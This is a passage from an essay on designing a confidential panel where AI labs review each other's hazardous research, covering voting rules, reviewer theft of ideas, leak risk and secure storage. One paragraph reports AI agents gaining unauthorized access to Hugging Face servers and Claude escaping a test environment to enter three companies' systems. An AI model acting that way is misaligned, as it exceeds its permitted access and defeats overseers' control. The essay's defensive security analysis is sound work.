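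A better rule would let one reviewer delay a paper but require two to withhold it. Any reviewer could hold a paper for, say, 30 days by explaining the danger in writing, and the others would then vote again. This should help because someone who has found a real attack can usually show it to their colleagues. If the honest reviewers always recognized a hazard once somebody pointed it out, the panel would publish 6% of dangerous papers when all three reviewers were honest and 16% when one was a rival pushing for release. A rival could still delay Lab A's paper by a month, so the panel should withdraw the right to delay from anyone whose objections are repeatedly voted down.

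The panel can order its four verdicts from mildest to strictest (publish, redact, delay, withhold) and take the middle of the three votes. If one honest reviewer votes to publish, the other votes to redact, and a rival votes to withhold, the verdict is to redact. The rival gains nothing by exaggerating, because a vote to redact would have had the same result.

### Written reasons and secret votes

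Reviewers should submit their votes and reasons before they see anyone else's. *AgentReview* (2024) simulated peer review with language models and found that the average rating fell from 5.11 to 3.35 as the number of malicious reviewers rose from none to three. A single malicious reviewer also lowered the normal reviewers' ratings by 0.14. The effect is small, and people may behave differently from language models, but submitting votes independently adds almost no work.

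The malicious reviewers also complained about a lack of novelty nearly three times as often as the others, who tended to discuss practical problems. Vague complaints like this are hard to disprove. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a form that would make objections easier to check. Before restricting a piece of research, a committee would have to record:

- who could misuse it, how, and on what scale
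- how plausible the misuse is and how much harm it would do
- whether redaction or controlled access would reduce the danger
- how much of the work will be released, and to whom
- a date or condition for reconsidering the decision

Failing to answer would be a reason to refuse the restriction, so Lab B's employee would have to describe a specific attack on water plants. A control engineer could then say whether the attack makes sense.

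The proposal deals with researchers who want to keep part of their own work private, so its committee needs changes before it can judge rivals' work. It has at least three members: the study's lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert in the subject. On a hazard panel, the lead researcher usually wants to publish, so they should answer questions but not vote. The form also requires reasons only when a committee restricts something, which would let a rival clear a dangerous paper without explaining why. Reviewers who vote to publish should have to say what the paper would add to an attacker's abilities and why that is acceptable.

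The proposal's public log of signed decisions makes sense when the main worry is that a lab will hide embarrassing results by claiming they are dangerous. But with rivals on the panel, Lab C could see from the signed votes whether Lab B's reviewer had kept a bargain, and a reviewer hoping for a job at Lab A might hesitate to vote against it. Signed votes would also undo much of the benefit of randomized assignment. Xing and Brian point out that when assignment is randomized, colluders can't tell whether a partner never bid or bid and lost.

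If reviewers were completely anonymous, nobody could hold a dishonest one to account, so the panel's staff should know who read each paper and how they voted. The submitting lab should get the reviewers' reasons in a single document, reworded so that the lab can't tell who wrote them.

### Appeals

The epistemic norms proposal would let a party appeal on the grounds that a restriction is too broad or poorly supported, that the committee wasn't independent enough, or that the restriction has outlasted its date for reconsideration. Its rule on fresh committees would still let one of the original three reviewers return, so a hazard panel should make sure that reviewer isn't the rival.

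Appeals put more strain on a small pool. Setting aside the first three readers leaves seven of the ten volunteers. Filling two seats from those seven requires a cap of at least 2/7, or about 0.29. Replacing the whole committee would require a cap of at least 3/7, or about 0.43, and six reviewers would then have seen the manuscript.

Submitting labs will appeal only verdicts that are too strict. If a rival helps to clear a dangerous paper, the lab that submitted it has no reason to complain, and outsiders learn of the danger only when the paper appears. The panel should let an outvoted reviewer appeal too, and wait a few days before releasing a paper over a reviewer's objection.

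The panel could also check some verdicts at random. The epistemic norms proposal uses a lottery to choose which important safety claims an independent team must verify, so researchers can't steer their weakest work away from scrutiny. The panel could draw six of its 60 manuscripts a year and give each to one extra reviewer with no ties to any lab. This would take only 72 hours a year, and rivals wouldn't know in advance which votes the reviewer would check.

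## Preventing reviewers from exploiting what they read

A reviewer from a rival lab can vote honestly and still misappropriate confidential material, which means using it for their own or their employer's gain. Misappropriation ranges from publishing a stolen paper to dropping a planned experiment because a competitor's manuscript showed that it would fail.

### How a lab can gain without copying

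Suppose Lab D submits a paper on a cheap way to train a small model to find software flaws, and one of the reviewers works at Lab B. Lab B has thought of ten approaches to the same problem. Each would cost $2 million to try and success would be worth $40 million, but Lab B's managers see only a 20% chance that any of the ten works. The first attempt would therefore have a 2% chance of success, worth $800,000 on average. This is less than the attempt would cost, so Lab B leaves the problem alone.

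The reviewer then tells the managers that the project deserves another look, without mentioning Lab D's method. If the managers conclude that one of their ten approaches must work, the project becomes very attractive. Trying $n$ approaches in random order takes $(n+1)/2$ attempts on average to find the right one, so with ten approaches they can expect to make 5.5 attempts and spend $11 million, for an expected profit of $29 million.

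Lab D's paper also lists six approaches that failed. If a reviewer steers colleagues away from those, they have four left to try. Finding the one that works then takes 2.5 attempts on average, which saves another $6 million. The paper may also show which product Lab D plans to launch, and Lab B could launch its own sooner in response.

In *Misuse of Received Manuscripts by Peer Reviewers*, Taichman, Jackson and colleagues surveyed people who had reviewed for the medical journal *Annals of Internal Medicine*. A few admitted using an unpublished manuscript for their own benefit, for example by changing their research plans or hurrying to submit their own paper on the subject.

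It is hard to prove that a lab has gained in this way, because competitors often make the same discovery independently. Suppose there is a 5% chance that Lab B's reviewer passes on what they learned, in which case Lab B is sure to release a similar method within a year. Suppose also that Lab B has a 40% chance of releasing one without any help. If a similar method does appear, the chance that the reviewer was responsible is

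$$\frac{0.05}{0.05+0.95\times 0.4}\approx 12\%.$$

The coincidence is most likely innocent, though it looks suspicious. Searching Lab B's files might not settle the matter, since they would hold no record of an experiment that nobody ran.

A reviewer who returns the files under a confidentiality agreement still knows what was in them. If a colleague at Lab B later proposes one of the six failed approaches, the reviewer has to say nothing while the lab wastes $2 million, object and reveal the secret, or decline to comment, which is also a hint. A year later, even a scrupulous reviewer may remember an idea but not where it came from.

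### Four cases that came to light

The known cases mostly involve cruder behaviour, because copied text, forwarded files and sudden trades leave evidence.

In 2015 Michael Dansinger and colleagues at Tufts University sent *Annals* a study of how different diets affect the particles that carry fat in the blood, and *Annals* rejected it. In February 2016 a German journal published the same work under the names of eight Italian physicians, with the text, tables and figures almost unchanged, according to the editorial *Egregious Plagiarism* (2017). Dansinger found the copy by luck. According to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Letter to a plagiarist*, the *Annals* editors found that one of the eight had reviewed the manuscript, and he confessed when they contacted him. The German journal retracted the paper. *Annals* did not name the reviewer, but it printed an open letter in which Dansinger told him that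 the research had taken five years and at least 4,000 hours.

Retraction Watch's *Caught Our Notice* later reported a fourth retraction for the same reviewer, though it had documented only a few such thefts by any reviewer. A hazard panel's withheld papers would be easy to steal, because few people would recognize a copy.

The NIH, which relies on about 27,000 reviewers to judge more than 80,000 grant applications a year, has had trouble on a larger scale. HHS Office of Inspector General's *NIH Has Acted To Protect Confidential Information Handled by Peer Reviewers* (2020) reported that by November 2019 the agency had barred 77 reviewers for breaking confidentiality. In less than two years it dismissed ten who had both broken confidentiality and concealed ties to foreign institutions. Some had shared critiques of applications, or their NIH passwords, with colleagues. At least two universities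 or research institutes fired the staff involved. The agency also dissolved two review groups after finding evidence of systematic collusion, and had other reviewers reassess the applications.

NIH learned of the ten cases from the FBI, its own staff, the reviewers' employers and other reviewers. It relies mainly on reviewers to report one another because it cannot watch thousands of people directly. Nobody knows how much the applicants lost. WRAL TechWire quoted the NIH director's worry that sharing applications gave others an opportunity to steal ideas, but that doesn't show that anyone did. Suspicion can also fall on innocent people. *Three Researchers Ousted from MD Anderson* (Hou) describes a cancer center that forced out three researchers after NIH raised concerns about five, and later cleared the last one under investigation.

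Sidney Gilman's case involved far more money. Gilman, a neurologist at the University of Michigan, chaired the committee that monitored the safety of an Alzheimer's drug trial run by Elan and Wyeth. He also earned about $1,000 an hour consulting for an expert network, a firm that sells investors conversations with specialists. One client was Mathew Martoma, who managed investments for a division of the hedge fund SAC Capital. According to the appeals court's opinion in *United States v. Martoma*, Gilman told Martoma when the safety committee would meet so that Martoma could book a call soon afterwards.

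*SAC Capital Portfolio Manager Mathew Martoma Sentenced In Manhattan Federal Court*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, describes what happened next. On July 17, 2008, Gilman received a confidential draft presentation showing that the drug had done badly. Martoma called him that day, and they discussed it for an hour and 45 minutes. Two days later Martoma flew to Michigan to go through the results again, and the day after that he spoke to the fund's owner. Over the following week the fund sold about $700 million of shares in the two companies and bet that their prices would fall. The companies presented the results on July 29, and Elan's shares closed about 42% lower the next day.

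The US stock market regulator, the SEC (2012), put the profits and avoided losses at more than $276 million. Gilman had received a little over $100,000 for consulting with Martoma and others at the funds. *Tip from Finra triggered SAC insider case* (InvestmentNews, 2013) cites people familiar with the investigation who said it stemmed partly from a 2008 referral, in which a stock exchange's surveillance unit flagged suspicious trades. Building the case took another four years. Martoma went to prison for nine years, while Gilman cooperated, agreed to repay more than $234,000 and avoided prosecution.

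HackerOne, a company that runs programs paying people who report software flaws, caught a dishonest employee much faster. From April to June 2022, an employee who sorted incoming reports anonymously sent copies of some to the same customers to claim a second reward. On June 22 a customer complained about one such message, doubting that it was an ordinary duplicate, which is common because researchers often find the same flaw. The Stack (2022) reported that HackerOne identified a likely culprit within 11 hours and cut off the employee's access within a day. HackerOne found that the employee had contacted seven customers, and fired the employee on June 30.

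Risky Biz News noted that rumours of HackerOne staff stealing reports had circulated for years without proof, partly because researchers kept learning that someone else had already reported the flaw they had found. The employee needed access to the reports to do the job, as a hazard panel's triage staff would, so a rule limiting reports to people who needed them would not have prevented the theft. TechTarget's *HackerOne incident raises concerns for insider threats* quotes an analyst who thought someone who passed the flaws to attackers might have been harder to catch, since customers would have had no strange messages to report.

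### How often researchers suspect theft

In Ho, Mak and colleagues' *Views on the peer review system of biomedical journals* (2013), 13.0% of 1,340 academics said reviewers sometimes made unauthorized use of their ideas, data or methods after rejecting a paper, and another 1.3% said this happened often. The remaining respondents chose "very rare/infrequent", which covers both people who had suspected one theft and people who had suspected none. The researchers emailed 28,009 people and fewer than one in twenty replied, so people with a grievance may be overrepresented.

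An author who sees a similar paper appear after a rejection usually can't tell whether a reviewer stole the idea, already had it, or had no part in the new paper. Authors will also miss real thefts, especially when a reviewer has only learned which experiments to avoid. The true rate could therefore be higher or lower than the survey's estimate.

Asking reviewers directly gives a lower figure. In the survey by Taichman and colleagues, 2% admitted using a manuscript for personal or academic benefit before it was published, and 11% had shown manuscripts to colleagues without permission. Only 44% of those invited replied, and guilty reviewers had good reason to ignore the invitation or lie. Yet 30% said they agreed to review partly to plan their own work, and 13% to find out what competitors were doing. Many of them must have learned something useful without considering it misuse.

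Neither survey gives a rate that a hazard panel could use, because both covered medical research, where most reviewers are academics competing for credit. An AI lab could make millions of dollars from the right hint. Even if theft is rare, suspicion matters, because American Scientist's *A Troubled Tradition* warns that authors who fear for their ideas may hold work back. A lab with that fear can stop submitting papers to the panel.

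### Confidentiality agreements and trading bans

Confidentiality agreements are the easiest defense. NIH reviewers must sign one before each meeting and cannot open the applications until they do. They promise not to disclose applications, share access or use the contents for personal gain. Signing takes a few minutes, and reviewers who break the rules can't then claim that nobody explained them.

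But all the barred NIH reviewers worked under confidentiality rules, and both Gilman and a second doctor who gave Martoma information had a duty to keep the trial secret. An agreement mainly makes it easier to punish someone after they are caught. For a shared panel, the penalty should also fall on the employer, which stands to gain most. Lab B could agree in advance to let an independent investigator inspect its research records after a credible complaint, and to give up its panel seats if the investigator finds misuse. NIH told the inspectors that it might similarly exclude an institution from future funding after repeated breaches.

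Trading bans are a small burden on reviewers unless they own a lot of shares. The ban should cover the five labs, their main suppliers, and anything else whose price could move when a hazard becomes public, such as Bitcoin if the hazard is a cryptographic attack. Telling a reviewer to stop trading one company's shares on a particular day could reveal which lab had submitted something important. A standing list of banned assets that applies to everyone on the panel avoids this.

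A ban only on trading would not have stopped Gilman, who was paid in consulting fees. Reviewers should also give up paid conversations with investors while they serve and for perhaps six months afterwards. This would cost some academics income, and the panel may have to pay them more. The staff could check compliance by asking for brokerage statements, though these won't show trades by a friend or bets from an anonymous cryptocurrency account. Share trading is still easier to police than the use of ideas, because exchanges keep records of every trade.

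### Cutting a paper down to a hazard summary

The panel could limit misuse by giving reviewers only what they need to judge the danger. For example, its staff could condense Lab D's paper into a two-page hazard summary.

| Full paper | Summary | What Lab B still learns | What the reviewer can no longer judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recipe for creating practice problems and scoring the model's answers | "A new training method that needs no special hardware" | Better training can solve the problem without a larger model | Whether the method works, and how easily someone could copy or improve it |
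| Training cost $40,000 | "Less than $100,000" | A small team could afford it | Whether the figure omits a costly step, such as using a larger model to write the practice problems |
| The model found 71% of the flaws in a test, up from 24% | "Close to the best public models of a year ago" | Roughly how far Lab D has got | Whether the test resembles a real attack |
| Six approaches that failed | Nothing | Nothing | How long an attacker would take to find the method alone |

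The summary hides the six failures, which were worth $6 million to Lab B in the earlier example. But Lab B still learns from it that the problem is solvable, which was worth $29 million. Hiding that would also hide what the small model can do, which is the hazard the reviewer has to know about.

The reviewer could still say that it would be dangerous to give everyone a cheap model this good at finding flaws. They could not say whether Lab D should withhold the paper or just cut the recipe, because they wouldn't know whether an attacker could rebuild the method from the rest. They would also have to trust the summary's claims about cost and performance.

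The panel's own staff should write the summary from the full paper, since Lab D has a reason to play down the danger. Lab D could then point out any trade secrets left in it. Summarizing all 60 manuscripts at six hours each would take 360 hours a year. Reviewers will also want to ask questions, and they can gradually work out the method from the answers. Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish up to 1,024 possibilities, so the staff should refuse questions that don't bear on the hazard.

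The best arrangement is probably to give the full paper to two reviewers with no ties to a rival lab, and only the summary to the reviewer who works for one. That reviewer could advise on how close other labs are to the same result, but should not have an equal vote on evidence they haven't seen. If the panel can't find two qualified reviewers without such ties, it must either show the full paper to a rival's employee or accept a less reliable verdict.

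### Clean teams and bars on related work

Companies planning a merger face a similar problem. They need to compare prices, costs and customers to judge the deal, but they remain competitors until it closes, and competition law limits what they may share. They often appoint a clean team, a small group allowed to see the other company's confidential material and barred for a time from work that could use it. Its members are usually outside advisers, or employees with no role in pricing or sales. They work in a separate data room, and lawyers check their reports before anyone else in either company reads them. If the deal collapses, employees on the team stay away from the affected business for an agreed period.

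A hazard panel could ask each of the five labs to lend it one researcher for a year. These researchers would use the panel's computers, stay out of their employers' research meetings and send their employers no reports. Afterwards they would spend, say, six months on unrelated work. This arrangement would separate reviewers from the colleagues who would benefit most from their knowledge, and give the panel people who understand current training methods.

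This is an expensive way to get reviews. If the five researchers filled one of the three seats on every manuscript, they would do 60 reviews a year between them, which would take 720 hours. If each researcher costs their employer $1 million a year, the labs would pay $5 million for those hours, or nearly $7,000 an hour. The researchers could spend the rest of their time on safety work that all five labs share, but a lab may still be reluctant to lend its best people.

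The clean team's separation also has to last longer than in a merger. Prices and sales plans go out of date within months, but knowing that an approach to training failed may still be useful two years later. A clean team also cannot stop a member from giving an old colleague a hint over dinner.

A bar on related work goes further and forbids reviewers to work on a manuscript's subject for a set time, wherever they are employed. The bar could end when the paper is published, since everyone can then use the method. For a withheld paper, it might last two years. This protects the submitting lab better than anything else short of hiding the paper, because reviewers cannot personally use the secret.

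The drawback is that specialists have to stop working on their specialty. A volunteer who reviews five manuscripts a year, each with a one-year bar, would soon be under about five bars at once. Someone whose whole career is in AI agents would be foolish to accept. The bars may also be hard to enforce, because California, where several leading labs are based, voids most agreements that stop people from practising their profession. An employer's promise to assign the reviewer to other projects is more likely to be enforceable, but it ends when the reviewer changes jobs.

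A bar on working on "training methods" would be too broad, because it would cover half of an AI lab. A bar on "creating practice problems for small models that find software flaws" would be so specific that the reviewer's manager could learn from it what Lab D had discovered. The reviewer could instead agree the exact wording with the panel's staff, who would tell the manager only which broad projects to keep the reviewer off. Such bars would be hard to justify for every paper, so the panel should use them only for the few manuscripts whose methods are worth the most to a rival.

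### Priority deposits

A lab can also protect its claim to have had a result first by making a priority deposit, which relies on the kind of hash described earlier. If $m$ is the exact file of the manuscript, $r$ is a long random string and $H$ is the hash function, the lab computes

$$c = H(r \,\|\, m),$$

where the bars mean joining the two texts end to end.

1. Before sending the manuscript to the panel, Lab D publishes $c$ somewhere that records the date and that it can't later change, such as several independent archives.
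2. Lab D gives the panel's staff $m$ and $r$ over the secure channel. They recompute $c$ to confirm that the deposit matches the paper under review.
3. If somebody later claims the result, Lab D shows $m$ and $r$ to an arbitrator, who repeats the calculation.

A match proves that Lab D had that exact text by the date of the deposit, because nobody knows a practical way to find a second text that gives the same hash. Lab D has to keep the exact file and the random string. The random string prevents the kind of guessing that exposed the title of Anthropic's lattice paper. It also stops someone with a leaked copy from using the public hash to check that the copy is genuine.

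The deposit would deter the kind of theft Dansinger suffered, since a reviewer who published the paper as their own would know the real authors could prove they had it earlier. It can also protect honest reviewers. If Lab B is working on a similar method, it can deposit its drafts before its employee reads Lab D's paper. If Lab D then complains, Lab B can show that it already had the idea.

But a deposit shows only who had a text and when, not who wrote it. A thief who deposits a stolen draft before its authors do would appear to have priority. A deposit also can't show that a later discoverer copied anything. If Lab B uses Lab D's method to train a private model, Lab D may never learn of it and would have no reason to open the deposit. A deposit doesn't secure a patent either, since patents generally go to the first inventor to file an application.

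Labs could also abuse deposits by publishing hashes of a hundred speculative papers and later revealing only the one that turned out to be right. The panel can discourage this by recording which deposit belongs to each submission and giving no weight to the others.

If the panel has withheld a paper, opening its deposit adds the arbitrator to the list of authorized readers. Lab D can reduce this exposure by hashing each section separately, with a different random string for each, and publishing all the hashes together. It could then prove that it had one harmless but distinctive section without revealing the attack. Even an unopened deposit shows that the lab has something it wants to protect, so a lab that expects to make many deposits could publish one hash every week, using a page of random text when it has nothing to deposit.

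## Keeping manuscripts from leaking or being stolen

A reviewer who secretly profits from a manuscript mostly harms the lab that wrote it, but a leaked manuscript can also harm the public. An authorized reader may disclose the text, deliberately or by accident, or an intruder may steal it from the panel's store. Disclosure becomes more likely as the number of readers grows, and a theft does more damage when the store holds more papers. The panel needs to choose discreet reviewers as well as encrypt the store, because neither measure protects against both risks.

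### Who might steal a manuscript

Intelligence agencies are the most capable thieves, and they may already have tried to steal from a similar body. SecurityWeek recalled that Dutch authorities expelled four alleged Russian agents in 2018 over an alleged attempt to hack the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, mentions the arrest that October of a Saudi national on suspicion of bugging a conference room used by OpenAI's executives. Criminals might use or sell an attack described in a manuscript, and an investor could trade on early news of one. A rival lab has less need to break in if one of its employees is already a reviewer.

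The intruder could also be an AI system. In July 2026, two of OpenAI's agents gained unauthorized access to the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Claude AI escapes isolated test environment, infiltrates three companies* (Zimmermann, 2026), Anthropic then checked its own models and found that Claude had got into three companies' systems. An agent could copy a manuscript while pursuing another goal.

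A panel can't defend itself equally well against all of these. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, defined five levels of security for the numbers that make up a trained model. Each level should withstand a stronger attacker than the one before:

1. amateurs
2. professional hackers looking for easy targets
3. criminal gangs and dishonest insiders
4. routine operations by the most capable state agencies
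5. the same agencies' top-priority operations

Manuscripts are harder to protect than models in one respect. A large model takes a long time to copy, so a company can slow a thief down by limiting how fast data leaves its network. That limit doesn't protect a 20-page paper, because anyone with access to it can photograph the pages or explain the main idea over the phone.

### How the risk grows with the number of readers

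The opening example calculated the chance of at least one leak as $1-(1-p)^n$, because $(1-p)^n$ is the chance that all $n$ readers keep the secret. It put $p$, the chance of a leak per reading, at one in 1,000. Nobody has measured $p$ for a hazard panel, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Chance of a leak per reading | 3 readers | 21 readers | 180 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 19% | 84% |
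| 0.1% | 0.3% | 2% | 16% |
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.2% | 2% |

One manuscript's committee has three readers, CIRG has 21 cryptographers, and the illustrative panel has a total of 180 readers for a year. To keep the yearly chance of a leak below 5%, the panel would need $p$, the chance of a leak per reader, to be under about one in 3,500.

Most leaks would do little harm, because most of the 60 manuscripts are safe to publish. If six are dangerous, they account for 18 readings. At a 1% chance of a leak per reading, the chance that at least one dangerous paper leaks in a year is about 17%. The panel can therefore save its most expensive precautions for the few papers that worry staff at triage, provided triage reliably identifies the dangerous ones.

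The formula assumes that readings are independent and equally risky, but the same people read several papers, and some are more careless than others. Suppose 36 volunteers read five papers each a year, and each volunteer has a 1% chance of being someone who leaks everything they read. The average is still 1.8 leaks a year, but because leaks now come in batches of five, the chance of at least one falls from 84% to 30%, and any year with a leak has at least five.

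If 20 people discuss all the panel's work in one chat channel, each manuscript effectively has 20 readers instead of three. Assuming a 1% chance of a leak per reader, the chance that it leaks rises from 3% to 18%. Anyone who steals one member's password can also read every conversation. One person's hint can also make others feel free to add their own, as may have happened when rumours spread about the lattice results. The panel should open a separate channel for each manuscript, admit only its reviewers and the staff handling it, and delete the messages after the appeal period.

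### Microsoft's early warnings to security firms

The best-documented case of sharing dangerous information with many outside readers is the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP). Since 2008, Microsoft has used it to tell security firms about flaws in its products shortly before releasing patches, so that the firms can prepare defences. About 100 firms received up to five days' notice, according to Red Hot Cyber (2025). Microsoft has often included proof-of-concept code, which shows how to trigger the flaw.

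In March 2012 Microsoft patched a serious flaw in the Windows feature for controlling a computer remotely. Proof-of-concept code appeared online within hours. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor From MAPP After NDA Violations* reports that Luigi Auriemma, who had found the flaw, recognized his own work in the code. He had sent it to the Zero Day Initiative, a program that passes such reports to software makers, and Infosecurity Magazine quoted him as saying that the data he gave them was unique. The leaked version also contained markers that Microsoft's security team used, so it had evidently passed through Microsoft.

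Microsoft (2012) soon acknowledged that the code appeared to match what it had given its partners under a strict confidentiality agreement. In May it expelled a Chinese firm, Hangzhou DPTech, for breaking that agreement, and Wee (2012), in *MAPP Update*, announced stronger controls. Network Computing's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor After Windows Exploit Leak* notes that Microsoft did not explain how it had identified DPTech. The markers linked the code to the program, but there is no public evidence that they identified a particular partner.

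The second suspected leak came before a patch and involved much more damage. In May 2025 a researcher at a hacking contest demonstrated an attack on SharePoint, which organizations use to share documents. Microsoft notified MAPP members on June 24, July 3 and July 7, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*. Attackers began probing SharePoint servers on July 7, a day before the first patch. Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025) reported that they breached more than 400 companies and government agencies, including the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons.

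Several security experts suspected a leak because of the dates, according to Reuters' *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system*. But with three notices in two weeks, an attack would likely start close to one of them by chance. The attackers may also have found the flaw themselves after the contest drew attention to SharePoint. In August, Claims Journal reported that it was still unclear how they had learned of it.

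Microsoft restricted its early-warning program without waiting for proof of a leak. The restrictions applied to firms in countries that require them to report software flaws to the government, including China, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). Instead of proof-of-concept code, these firms began receiving a general written description at the same time as the patch. Under Microsoft's current rules, they get general information six hours before the monthly update. This leaves less to leak, but it also gives the firms less time and detail to protect their customers.

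A hazard panel could face the same legal problem, since a confidentiality agreement can't override a law that requires a reviewer to report what they learn. Before sending anything, the staff should ask reviewers from every country about such duties, especially those who work for a government.

MAPP also gives a rough estimate of $p$. Monthly warnings to 100 firms over 17 years come to about 20,000 deliveries. If the 2012 leak was the only one, firms leaked about one delivery in 20,000. Counting SharePoint as well doubles the rate to one in 10,000. At those rates, the panel's 180 readings would carry a 1–2% chance of a leak each year.

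This is probably too optimistic for a hazard panel. Microsoft may have missed some leaks, the number of partners has varied, and a partner usually has to keep a warning secret for only a few days. The 11% of medical reviewers who admitted to showing manuscripts to colleagues were less careful, but that figure covers their whole reviewing careers, so it is consistent with a rate of 1% or less per reading. The true rate for a hazard panel could be almost anywhere between Microsoft's rate and 1%, which is a good reason to limit the number of readers.

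### How long to keep the papers

The panel receives 60 manuscripts a year. It holds 180 at any time if it keeps each one for three years, or about $60\times 60/365\approx 10$ if it deletes each one after 60 days. If there is a 5% chance each year that an intruder breaks in and copies everything, the expected number of manuscripts stolen per year is $0.05\times 180=9$ with the longer period and $0.05\times 10=0.5$ with the shorter one.

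An expected loss of nine papers overstates the harm, because the labs will have published most of the 180 stored papers by the time of a leak. If the panel withholds six papers a year, a three-year store holds about 18 withheld papers, and the expected loss is 0.9 of them. But these papers matter most, and they are the ones the panel will be most tempted to keep in case of a complaint.

The calculation also assumes that the intruder copies what is there and leaves. An intruder who stays for a year will also see 60 new papers arrive, for a total of 70 with the shorter period and 240 with the longer one. The expected losses become 3.5 and 12 papers. Deleting papers sooner still cuts the loss, but only to about a third instead of an eighteenth, so the panel also has to notice intruders quickly.

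Sixty days should be enough for a review, a 30-day delay requested by one reviewer, and a short appeal. If the panel needs the text again later, the submitting lab can supply it and the staff can use the stored fingerprint to confirm that it is the same version. The staff can encrypt every manuscript with its own key and destroy the key on the deletion date, so that any forgotten backup becomes unreadable. The reviewers' written reasons may also describe how to carry out the attack, so the panel could keep a short version that omits the method and return the full reasons to the lab.

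### What intruders took from similar stores

An intruder read some of Mozilla's private records of flaws in its Firefox browser because someone with special access had apparently used the same password on another website. Mozilla's *Improving Security for Bugzilla* (2015) reports that the intruder opened 185 private entries, 53 of which described severe flaws. Mozilla had already fixed 43 of those in the released browser. The other ten stayed unfixed after the intruder saw them, in one case for 335 days. Someone used one of the ten to collect private data from Firefox users who visited a Russian news site.

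The intruder had access to Mozilla's tracker for at least eleven months and perhaps almost two years. Mozilla engineer bholley writes in *the right fix* that the intruder searched it for one particular kind of flaw. Organizing sensitive material so that it is easy to search also helps thieves. After the breach, Mozilla (2015) required a second proof of identity at login, gave fewer people special access and limited what each could do. If each volunteer on a hazard panel can open only the five papers assigned to them, a stolen password exposes at most five papers.

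Microsoft suffered a similar breach in 2013 and did not disclose it. Five former employees described it to Menn, who reported it in *Microsoft's own bug tracking database was hacked in 2013* (2017). The database listed critical, unfixed flaws in Windows and other software, and little more than a password protected it. Microsoft compared the stolen entries with later attacks on other organizations. It found that attackers had used some of the same flaws, but concluded that they could have learned about those flaws elsewhere. Three of the former employees thought the study had too little data to be conclusive, partly because it relied on automatic crash reports, and sophisticated attacks seldom cause crashes.

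After a theft, a hazard panel could rarely tell whether an attacker had used a stolen paper or worked out the method alone. It should therefore commit in advance to telling the affected labs promptly, without waiting for proof of misuse. After its own breach, Mozilla published what it knew and urged users to update their browsers.

In 2020 intruders stole documents about COVID-19 vaccines from the European Medicines Agency (EMA). The breach affected one computer application, and EMA reported that the intruders had accessed documents belonging to other organizations. Reuters (2021) relayed a Dutch newspaper's report, based on sources close to the investigation, that a Russian intelligence agency and Chinese spies were responsible. Some of the material later appeared online, including internal emails about how the agency was evaluating the vaccines. EMA said the intruders had manipulated some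 of the correspondence in a way that could undermine trust in vaccines. It later explained that individual emails were authentic, but that the intruders had combined messages from different people and added titles.

Reviewers' messages can be worth stealing even when the paper is harmless. A thief could start a panic by publishing a reviewer's early worry about an attack on banks without the later message that resolved it. The panel could use cryptographic fingerprints of the final verdict and reasons to prove that a document was altered, but not to show what a thief left out.

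In January 2024 an intruder broke into the system where US chemical plants filed their security plans and assessments of their weaknesses. CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, found no evidence that the intruder took any data (CISA, 2024). It had encrypted the files and kept the keys out of the intruder's reach. But the system still held files from as far back as June 2007, so CISA had to warn the people affected by those as well. It had no contact details for the workers whom companies had submitted for terrorist screening, so it had to ask the companies to notify them.

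The most recent case was in November 2025, when a bug in OpenReview, a website that runs peer review for many AI conferences, exposed the names behind anonymous papers and reviews. ICLR's organizers reported that people had copied the details of more than 10,000 submissions, 45% of the conference's total. OpenReview fixed the bug within about an hour of hearing from the organizers, but the data was already circulating, and some people may have known of the bug for 16 days. Outsiders harassed reviewers and offered them bribes. One person posted comments on 600 papers that named their reviewers.

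After a bug in OpenReview leaked data, ICLR froze discussion, restored the reviews to an earlier version and gave each paper a new area chair, the person who weighs the reviews. The bug did little harm to ACL Rolling Review, another review system, because nearly all its reviews were already final, according to its *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025). A hazard reviewer could hand over the paper itself, so a briber would want more than a better score. The staff should therefore keep the list of who is reading what on a separate computer with no internet connection.

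### Ways to store and show a manuscript

The table compares six measures. The last column is only a rough guess at the strongest attacker each measure could help resist if the panel carried it out well, because RAND's levels describe a whole organization's security.

| Measure | What it protects against | Main weakness | Main cost | RAND level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading room at the submitting lab | Theft from the panel, since no copy leaves the lab | Readers can still remember and talk | Travel, and the lab learns who the reviewers are | Same as the lab's |
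| Central encrypted store | Theft of stored files | A hacked computer on which someone is reading | Permanent security staff | 2 or 3 |
| Split custody of the keys | One dishonest or hacked keyholder | Papers are exposed while open | Delays when keyholders are away | 3, perhaps 4 |
| Individually marked copies | Readers who pass on the file | Rewording, or talking | Preparing each copy | Only insiders at level 3 |
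| Short embargo | Long exposure | Defenders may need more time | Rushed reviews and repairs | Helps at every level, but stops nobody alone |
| Hidden titles and submissions | Rumours, and thieves choosing a target | Does not protect the text | Outsiders can't check what labs submit | Same as for a short embargo |

**Reading rooms** add the least risk of theft. Reviewers leave their phones outside, read on a computer with no network connection and leave their notes behind. If each of the 180 readings required a $2,000 trip, travel would cost $360,000 a year. More seriously, Lab A would see who came to read its paper, which would remove much of the protection against bribes, favours and retaliation. It could also see which pages they spent longest on. The panel could run its own room instead, but would then have to transport and guard the manuscripts.

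**A central encrypted store** suits people who live far apart. The keys have to be kept somewhere else, as the chemical plant filings show. Reviewers should read papers through a viewer that doesn't allow downloads, though they can still photograph the screen with a phone. The system should record every page opened and alert the staff when anyone tries to open a paper they weren't assigned. Someone also has to check the record. Mozilla had a record of exactly what its intruder opened and when, but took many months to find the intruder.

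**Split custody** stops any one person from unlocking the store. Suppose the key is a number $s$. The staff choose a random number $a$ and give three keyholders one point each on the line

$$f(x)=s+ax,$$

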